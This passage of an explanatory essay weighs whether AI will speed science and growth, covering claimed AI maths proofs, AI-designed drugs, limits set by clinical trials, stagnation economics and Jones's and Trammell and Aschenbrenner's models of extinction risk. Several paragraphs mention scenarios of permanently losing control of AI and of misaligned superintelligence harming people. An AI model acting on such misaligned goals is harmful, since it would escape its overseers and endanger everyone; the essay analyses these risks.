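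Between those two events, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the model took about 88 hours to develop its answer and another 17 to formalise and verify it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from it so far. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans".

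People can trust a proof they don't understand if a computer has checked it. A mathematician or an AI system rewrites the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from what came before. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is much easier than following the whole argument.

These proofs are strong evidence that AI can solve problems faster than people, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems people never could. Mathematicians were already closing in on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, of the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for much longer, so it is more likely to have been beyond their reach, but a human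 mathematician worked on that proof too. Success in mathematics is also little evidence of how fast medicine could advance, because proofs don't require the cell cultures, patients and factories that medicine does.

### Claims that still need checking

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems.

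The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, Mint reported. Those 17 make up about 2% of the total, but mathematicians had hardly begun reading, so the final error rate could be much higher. OpenAI has formalised many of the proofs in Lean and accepts that the others may contain mistakes.

Human reviewers will find the rest hard to check. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who opened one of the papers because he had long been interested in the problem. He found the paper so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, doubts OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single AI agent answering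 a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he recommends treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the work.

At least one of the disputed results now has independent support. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November establishes the result whether or not OpenAI's argument is sound.

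On 23 September Anthropic made the most disputed claim in biology, that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of the genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need weeks or months for the same analysis.

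Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had shared key findings with Claude while using it for his research and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work.

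If Anthropic is right, Claude took a day to find a system that few people had noticed. A human group had found it first, however, and no one yet knows what it does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Finding out what the system does will take laboratory experiments, which human scientists still carry out at Anthropic.

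### How drugs designed with AI are doing

By mid-November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13% of those on a placebo. But AI deserves only part of the credit, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and the drug acts on a protein that researchers already knew to be a promising target. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

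Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, which never got past an early trial. Drugs designed with AI have tended to do better than others in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. But Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that this advantage may not last. That would make sense if AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties but not yet at working out what causes a disease.

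Rentosertib is a better test, because AI proposed both the drug and the protein it blocks. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 mL. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. The result is promising, but the trial was short and only some patients took the highest dose. A larger trial began in September 2026.

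Cures for most diseases are still a forecast. The trials so far don't rule them out, but they have shown promise for only a few drugs, which is far less than a century of progress in a decade.

### Why more intelligence may not bring proportional speed

The main objection to Amodei's timetable is that thinking is only part of the work. After someone designs a drug, researchers have to test it on cells and animals, which can take months, and then on people in three phases, with more patients each time. The company has to manufacture the drug reliably in large quantities, and a regulator has to review the evidence. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the other stages still take just as long. Thinking then takes up a smaller share of the total time, so each further gain in intelligence saves less time.

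Suppose that a fraction f of the total time goes on work that AI can do k times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

However large k becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f). If half the work can't go any faster, even an infinitely intelligent AI could at most double the overall speed.

Rentosertib is a real example of this. Its developers took about 18 months to go from identifying the target protein to choosing a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. TechBio 3.0 gives three to five years as the usual time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* recommends caution about the 18-month figure because it was reported by the industry. FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI show that Phase I usually takes several months and Phase II several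 months to two years. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), Zuojun Xu, who leads rentosertib's Phase III trial, expects final approval three to four years after the trial starts, under favourable conditions.

The table uses the midpoint of each range and half a year for "several months". The 18 months and Xu's estimate are for rentosertib, and the other figures are typical durations.

| Stage (years) | Usual design time | Rentosertib's design time | Instant design |
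|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Phase I | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase II | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Phase III to approval | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **9.25** | **6.75** | **5.25** |

Design takes up 43% of the usual total time (f = 0.43), and AI made it about 2.7 times as fast (k = 2.7), so the whole process became about 1.4 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the process would be less than 1.8 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, because the table leaves out the gaps between stages and the animal safety tests that come before Phase I. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau.

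The formula also applies to AI research. If Anthropic's staff and METR are both right, so that a twelvefold gain in productivity only doubled the company's progress, then the work AI sped up had previously taken about 55% of the time.

### Whether AI could shorten the trials

Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but his tenfold speed-up applies to the number of discoveries, not to the time each one takes, because a thousand teams can run a thousand trials at once. The first cures would still take years, but many more would follow. A larger number of cures matters less to someone who is already dying and needs a particular drug soon. Trials also have to draw on the same limited pool of patients. The Phase III trial of rentosertib needs about 320 people with an uncommon disease and is recruiting them at 47 centres, or about seven at each.

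Some of the wait for trial results has little to do with biology. Each patient in that trial takes the drug for only 12 months, but the registry entry lists October 2029 as the expected date of the main results, about 37 months after the first patient's first dose. Recruitment probably takes up much of the other two years, since the last patient to join also needs a full year of treatment. AI could help find suitable patients faster without any new understanding of the disease.

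Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Drugs that work very well can also qualify for faster approval. The mRNA Covid vaccines received approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

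Zasocitinib shows where this argument fails. The gap between 70% and about 12% is so wide that roughly ten patients in each group would normally be enough to show that the drug works. Yet Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus, bases its application on results from nearly 3,000 patients. Companies also use large trials to look for rare side effects and to compare a drug with its rivals. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however well the drug works.

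Better models of biology could reduce the number of drugs that fail, which would help even if trials took as long as they do now. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% of those pass Phase II, and 25 to 30% of those pass Phase III, so about 6% get through all three. If AI raised the success rate in both later phases to 60%, about 25% would get through (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the same number of trials would produce four times as many drugs. The 60% is only an illustration, and it is too early to know whether AI can achieve it.

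The most ambitious reply is that AI could make some trials unnecessary. Amodei hopes for cell models, animal models or even simulations that accurately predict what a drug will do in people. But it would be hard to know when to trust them. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and scientists could test its predictions by measuring new ones. There is no comparable record of what drugs do throughout the human body. Developers could test a simulation against past trials, but a new kind of drug might behave in ways that no past trial covered. The only sure way to check a simulation's five-year predictions for such a drug would be to follow patients taking it for that long.

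Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial that waited to see whether people lived to 150 would outlast the researchers who began it. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without knowing that they had. He thinks they most need a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that they could judge a treatment without waiting for people to grow old. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib consistently lowered patients' "biological age" on six such measures. But these measures are only estimates, and a drug could lower them without extending anyone's life.

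## What stagnation would mean

Opponents of restraint often describe the cost of forgoing such advances as stagnation, but people use the word for several quite different situations.

In its mildest sense, stagnation means slower growth than there might have been. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing 10% doubles in about seven. If superintelligence could bring 10% growth, a world that refused to build it would give up enormous wealth but would still get richer every year.

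Research can also become less productive, so that the same progress takes more and more effort. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories notices this as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

A permanent halt is much more serious, and it is the only kind that counts as stagnation in the strict sense. People would go on living, but a child born in 2300 would have the same medicines, machines and dangers as one born today.

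Giving up superintelligence would probably make growth slower than it might have been, since both doomers and accelerationists expect the technology to be extremely powerful. Research productivity began falling long before anyone could build such a system, so giving it up would not cause that decline, but it would rule out one possible remedy. Nor would it halt progress by itself, because human researchers would keep working with the AI they already have. A halt would need another cause, such as a shortage of researchers or a ban broad enough to stop ordinary science.

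### Ideas are getting harder to find

Long-run growth depends on how many researchers there are and how much each achieves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured both for a range of industries, products and firms. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then calculated research productivity by dividing a growth rate, such as that of crop yields, by the number of researchers.

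Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year, which means it halved roughly every ten years. Across the whole US economy, it fell by about 5% a year.

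These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling now adds billions, so each researcher adds far more transistors than before. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because steady growth in living standards means growth by a constant percentage each year. They found that sustaining this growth takes more and more researchers, which doesn't imply that scientists have become less able.

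Chips also show that research can become much less productive without progress stopping. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. But they cannot multiply their research staff by 18 every few decades forever, since two more such increases would require over 300 times as many researchers as today.

Much of the extra effort in the wider economy came from changes that people can't keep repeating, such as sending a larger share of the population to university. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, cites an estimate that such temporary changes account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. If they ended and nothing replaced them, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year, and incomes would take some 230 years to double.

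That would be close to stagnation. It also weakens a common objection to the accelerationists, that the world reached 2% growth without advanced AI and so can keep growing at that rate without it. But the calculation is rough, and there are other ways to find researchers. Aschenbrenner's post mentions the many talented people kept out of research by poverty in China and India and by barriers against women.

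Eventually there may also be fewer people to recruit. In rich countries women already have fewer than two children on average, and Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if the world's population shrinks instead of levelling off. If each person produces a fixed number of new ideas a year and the population falls by 1% a year, all future ideas add up to only 100 years' worth at the starting rate. In standard growth models, living standards then level off while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones also finds that a society can get trapped in this outcome even if it adopts the best policy, if it does so too late.

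The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would grow until the 2080s, so this threat is not close. It would also largely disappear if AI could do researchers' work. That might not require superintelligence, since a system as good as an ordinary scientist could make up for the missing people if it were cheap to copy. A ban on anything more capable would still allow this, but a ban on AGI probably would not.

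### Whether growth has already stalled

In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* that the United States had run out of easy gains. It had settled its free land, exploited the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and sent most of its clever children to school. His main evidence was that the typical American family's income had grown much more slowly since 1973 than before. By stagnation he meant slow growth rather than a halt, and he predicted in the subtitle that the country would eventually recover.

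Official figures for output per hour worked support him only in part. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by roughly half that until 1995. Growth rose to about 3% a year until 2004, as companies adopted computers and the internet, then slowed to about 1.5% until 2019. Between 2019 and 2025 it was about 2% a year. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, a little below its average earlier in the century. Growth has slowed at times, but nothing in these figures looks like a halt.

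Critics also question Cowen's income data. The usual figures leave out taxes and employers' payments for health insurance, and they don't adjust for households getting smaller. Typical incomes have grown noticeably faster on measures that account for these things. Critics are also right that official statistics miss the value of free services such as online search, but the economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that even generous estimates of that value fall far short of the output lost to the slowdown after 2004.

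### Thiel's case against fear

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, attributes much of the slowdown to fear. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he says that progress in most fields outside computing has been much slower since the 1970s. He blames regulation, universities and a more risk-averse culture, but he thinks the deeper cause was "something dangerous and scary about where a lot of science and technology had gone". He says people reacted to nuclear weapons some decades later, and then tried to slow science down. One of his examples is nuclear power, which could supply electricity without carbon emissions but is unacceptable to people who worry that reactors could help someone build a bomb.

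Thiel admits that caution might make society harder to blow up, though the result could be "this really lame world where nothing happens". His instinct is to resist that trade-off. Without technology that does more with less, he argues, politics becomes a choice between runaway deficits and cruel rationing.

He expects AI to replace more work than it assists, worries that a few large companies will capture the returns, and doubts that it can close the American budget deficit. But if society has no other source of growth, he says, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

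In a later essay with Sam Wolfe, Thiel gives the argument a religious form. According to Fortune (2026), they describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Fortune points out that this description also exactly fits anyone who wants to regulate Thiel. He has a financial interest in avoiding regulation, but that doesn't make him wrong, and some doomers share his worry that a world body strong enough to enforce a permanent ban could become a tyranny.

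His explanation of the slowdown fits some industries better than others. Fear of accidents and weapons plausibly held back nuclear power. But hardly anyone was afraid of denser computer chips, and research productivity fell steeply there too. Reducing fear will not solve the problem in fields where ideas have become harder to find.

People could be right to fear AI even though they were wrong to fear nuclear reactors. Thiel's argument is strongest if AI is the only remaining source of growth and its dangers resemble those of earlier technologies. He supports the first condition with a sketch of fifty years of economic history but says little in the interview about the second.

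### Why standing still might be dangerous

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of several kinds of existential catastrophe, or ways humanity could lose its future. Under permanent stagnation, people survive but never come close to the most advanced technology possible. By that standard, a ban on AI that kept humanity from ever reaching that level would be a disaster of the same class as extinction. The two could still differ greatly in severity. At least for anyone who gives special weight to people already alive, the deaths of eight billion people would be a far greater loss than a halt under which they live ordinary lives.

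In a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber partway up a cliff, who will be safe at the top but will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels without developing good alternatives. If it stopped now, people might be able to engineer deadly viruses but not defend against them. MacAskill thinks stagnation could last for centuries or longer, though a single dynamic society could restart growth.

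Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this idea into a model. It formalises the "time of perils", the view that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end either in lasting safety or in disaster. They begin by assuming that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then a sum over all the levels that humanity passes through:

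total risk = sum of (yearly risk at each level × years spent at that level)

The probability of survival is e^(−total risk), where total risk is the yearly risk added up over time. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology without changing the yearly risk there. If the dangerous levels carry a yearly risk of 0.1% and take 100 years to cross, the total risk is 0.1, which gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If people cross them twice as fast, the chance falls to about 5%. If they stop halfway, the yearly risk continues indefinitely and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

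This assumes that the dangerous levels come to an end. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at almost any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason why a richer world might become safer. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce risk, by banning a dangerous process or paying to detect pandemics early:

yearly risk = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale of the risk, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. New technology makes the world more dangerous (α is positive), and giving up some possible consumption makes it safer. Because β is larger than α, a society that spends all its new wealth on safety can reduce the risk without consuming less than before.

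A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so at first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and eventually the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some forms of pollution have followed one. In the model, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if additional consumption loses value quickly (a curvature γ above 1).

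In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at 0.1% a year and let it rise for about 25 more years before it declines. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation illustrates the effect and is not a forecast.

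A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, drew the lesson that "Waiting does not eliminate risk. It compounds it." Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful. They say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

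### Where the model breaks down

The result can fail if some technologies speed up and others don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. If the dangerous technology grows slowly enough, humanity may survive indefinitely, but above some speed catastrophe becomes certain. A doomer could say that this describes AI, with capabilities advancing faster than the research that would make them safe.

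It can also fail if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose the yearly risk rises with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk of developing a given set of technologies by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, the total halves. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds in Russian roulette. If rushing makes experiments more dangerous, ζ is greater than 1. At 1.5, for example, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41%. If all the danger comes from development, stopping completely is the safest option.

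Good policy could still make faster progress safer in some of these cases, if a safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses does this, but protective equipment for each laboratory does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous.

AI probably poses two kinds of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger one. Slowing down without doing anything else makes things worse, because it adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. In Gan's model, delay helps when a company uses the time for safety research, which protects people from every later system.

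Gan illustrates this with judgements from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. In one scenario, the company developing the AI first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path and finishes at most a year late. The project puts the risk in that case at about 8%, assuming safety research is fairly productive, which nobody has measured. Because the 75% is also an assumption, these figures can't establish how dangerous AI is, but they illustrate how a short delay could reduce risk even though standing still forever would not.

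In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year jump in technology multiplied the chance of survival by about 1.011. If AI provided that jump but carried a one-off extinction risk above about 1.1%, it would leave humanity less likely to survive, and most published estimates of the risk are higher. An accelerationist can reply that AI would move technology forward by much more than ten years. On the same numbers, a jump of 30 to 40 years would make up for a 5% risk, and Amodei hopes for 50 to 100 years of progress in biology alone. But the jump would make up for the risk only if it included defences as well as new dangers.

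Another assumption is that a sensible planner remains in charge. In the online discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't go away as they get richer. Competition between companies can have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of doom.

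The planner might also no longer be human. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the formula was meant for an economy run by people. If AI systems ran it, and developers had fixed the systems' values before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, the systems might never take the necessary precautions. In the model, rising wealth makes the world safer because people who value their lives decide how to use it.

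### How long a halt could safely last

A halt is easier to undo than extinction, but it might become hard to end if the population had shrunk too far, if skills had died out, or if a world government stayed in power by preventing change. These risks are reasons to avoid an open-ended ban, but they apply much less to a ten-year halt.

The danger of waiting depends on how risky the world is without more advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year may be too high. In a forecasting tournament reported in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), specialists put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, or about 0.08% a year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 1%, or about 0.013% a year.

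At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk would reach 5% after about 50 years of stagnation. At the superforecasters' rate, it would take about 400 years. Both groups' estimates include extinction caused by AI, so if AI development were halted, the risk should be lower and take longer to reach 5%, unless the halt itself created new dangers. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% could therefore accept a halt of several decades without making extinction more likely, even if AI would remove every other danger as soon as it arrived.

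## How much extinction risk faster growth could be worth

Comparing extinction risks with each other leaves out what people would gain if AI went well. They could become much richer and live much longer. People often accept a small risk of death for less, such as better pay on an oil rig. The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify.

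In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson poses an informal version of the question. He defines a person's "Faust parameter", named after the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%. His figure is an intuition, whereas Jones starts from the price people already put on a risk of death.

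### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) begins with a simple model in which people choose how long to run an AI. While it runs, their consumption grows by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. They choose in advance and face the whole risk at once. If they survive, they keep the higher level of consumption forever.

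Deciding how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth requires knowing how much people value a year of life. Americans typically value it at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption to them.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%, which is worth 0.1 of a year's consumption in every year that people live. It also gives them a 1% chance of losing all those years, and at six years' consumption each, the expected loss is 0.06. The gain is larger, so they should continue. As they get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when the gain and the loss are equal:

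value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10

How soon they reach 10 depends on the curvature, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

With logarithmic utility, people stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The total risk of extinction by then is one in three. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, people stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, they stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

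If the AI carries a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7% (10% divided by 6).

### Why enormous wealth may add little

Curvature matters so much because it determines whether well-being has a ceiling. If γ is 2, Jones's formula for the well-being someone gets from a year of life is

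well-being = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The 7 comes from the present value of life, since a year is worth 6 when c is 1. No amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7. The table shows how different curvatures affect the same gains in wealth.

| Consumption | Well-being, γ = 1 | Well-being, γ = 2 | Well-being, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
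| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times today's | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

A person with a γ of 2 therefore has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption could bring, so it makes little sense for them to risk that for a chance at the remaining seventh. As they get richer, a year of their life becomes worth more money, mainly because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being.

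*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that most estimates of γ by economists are above 1, and it treats 0.7 to 2 as comfortably covering the reasonable ones. But economists usually estimate γ from decisions such as how much to save or work, which may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk people would accept.

New goods could also raise the ceiling. An eighteenth-century king could not buy antibiotics at any price, so the best life money could buy was worse then than it is now. If AI led to new goods that mattered as much, Jones's formula would understate what people could gain.

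### The risk cutoff

Jones's second model calculates the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which people should still adopt AI, so it doesn't need an estimate of the actual risk. People either adopt AI permanently or give it up permanently. If they adopt it, they face a single risk of extinction at the start. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI.

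A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year, giving later years less weight. For γ at 2, the total is

welfare = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which later years lose weight. Jones sets r at 2%, of which one percentage point comes from mortality. The other is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were already at the ceiling, and the second is how far they fall short of it.

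- Without AI, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325.
- With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 341.7.

If the probability of extinction is δ, the expected welfare from adopting AI is (1 − δ) × 341.7, because extinction counts as zero. That equals 325 when δ is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, so people should adopt AI only if the risk is lower than this.

Infinite consumption from the first day would raise welfare only to 350, because everyone would be at the ceiling. The cutoff would then be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% already gets people two-thirds of the way from 325 to 350, so infinite consumption would add only the remaining third.

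AI might also save lives. Suppose it halves the yearly risk of dying, from 1% to 0.5%, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Then r falls to 1.5%, welfare rises to 458, and the cutoff to 29%. Longer lives account for nearly all of this, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if AI halved mortality without speeding up growth.

Saved lives count for so much because, unlike extra consumption, they don't run into the ceiling. A second year of life is as good as the first, which isn't true of a second car. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Someone who dies of cancer at 50 loses as many years as someone killed by an AI at 50, so it can make sense to accept some risk from AI in exchange for a larger reduction in the risk from cancer.

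Jones gives cutoffs for three curvatures. He uses 1.01 to represent logarithmic utility.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The largest disagreements about curvature lie between the first two rows. With γ at 1.5, the same method gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 10% for growth alone. With γ at 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite well-being, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

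For someone with a γ of 2, the decision depends largely on how much AI improves medicine. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is well above the cutoff if AI only speeds up growth, but below it if AI also halves mortality. On these numbers, accelerationists have a much better argument when they appeal to cures rather than wealth.

The medical argument works only if people could not get the same cures without powerful AI. If ordinary research and narrow AI would halve mortality anyway, powerful AI would add only growth, and the cutoff would fall back to about 4%. Slow clinical trials weaken the argument much less. If mortality halved 20 years after AI arrived instead of immediately, the cutoff would still be about 23%, because the planner also counts the people who would live after that. The delay would matter far more to someone who is ill today, so Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people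 already alive, needs separate treatment.

### Giving more weight to the future

In Jones's model, caring about future generations makes people accept less extinction risk only if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

He makes the planner care more about the future by lowering the discount rate until r is 0.55% without AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but saves no lives, the cutoff when γ is 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls because the planner places more value on the future that extinction would destroy, and that future would eventually become rich even without AI. As r approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

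If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Lower mortality reduces r from 0.55% to 0.05%. A constant yearly benefit is worth 1/r times one year's benefit, so its value rises from about 180 times one year's benefit to 2,000 times. This elevenfold increase in the value of the future can justify accepting a very large risk of extinction.

The 91% comes partly from how the model treats births. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. He also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The population then doubles and stops growing, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

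These results also depend on the choice being permanent. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a very long delay is worth accepting for a small reduction in risk, because people would still get the benefits afterwards. If a planner can have longer lives a century later at a lower risk, accepting a 91% chance of extinction today is far worse than waiting.

### Testing the assumptions

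Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simple model are "completely made up". When utility is logarithmic, the best plan depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 1%, it is to run the AI for 40 years, at 1.5% for about seven years, and at 2% not at all. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk accurately enough to choose between those plans. The cutoff removes the need to guess the risk in advance, but people still have to compare the cutoff with some estimate of the real risk.

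Jones also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, an assumption that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes in this kind of work. Someone who doubts it can keep Jones's cutoffs and estimate a lower actual risk.

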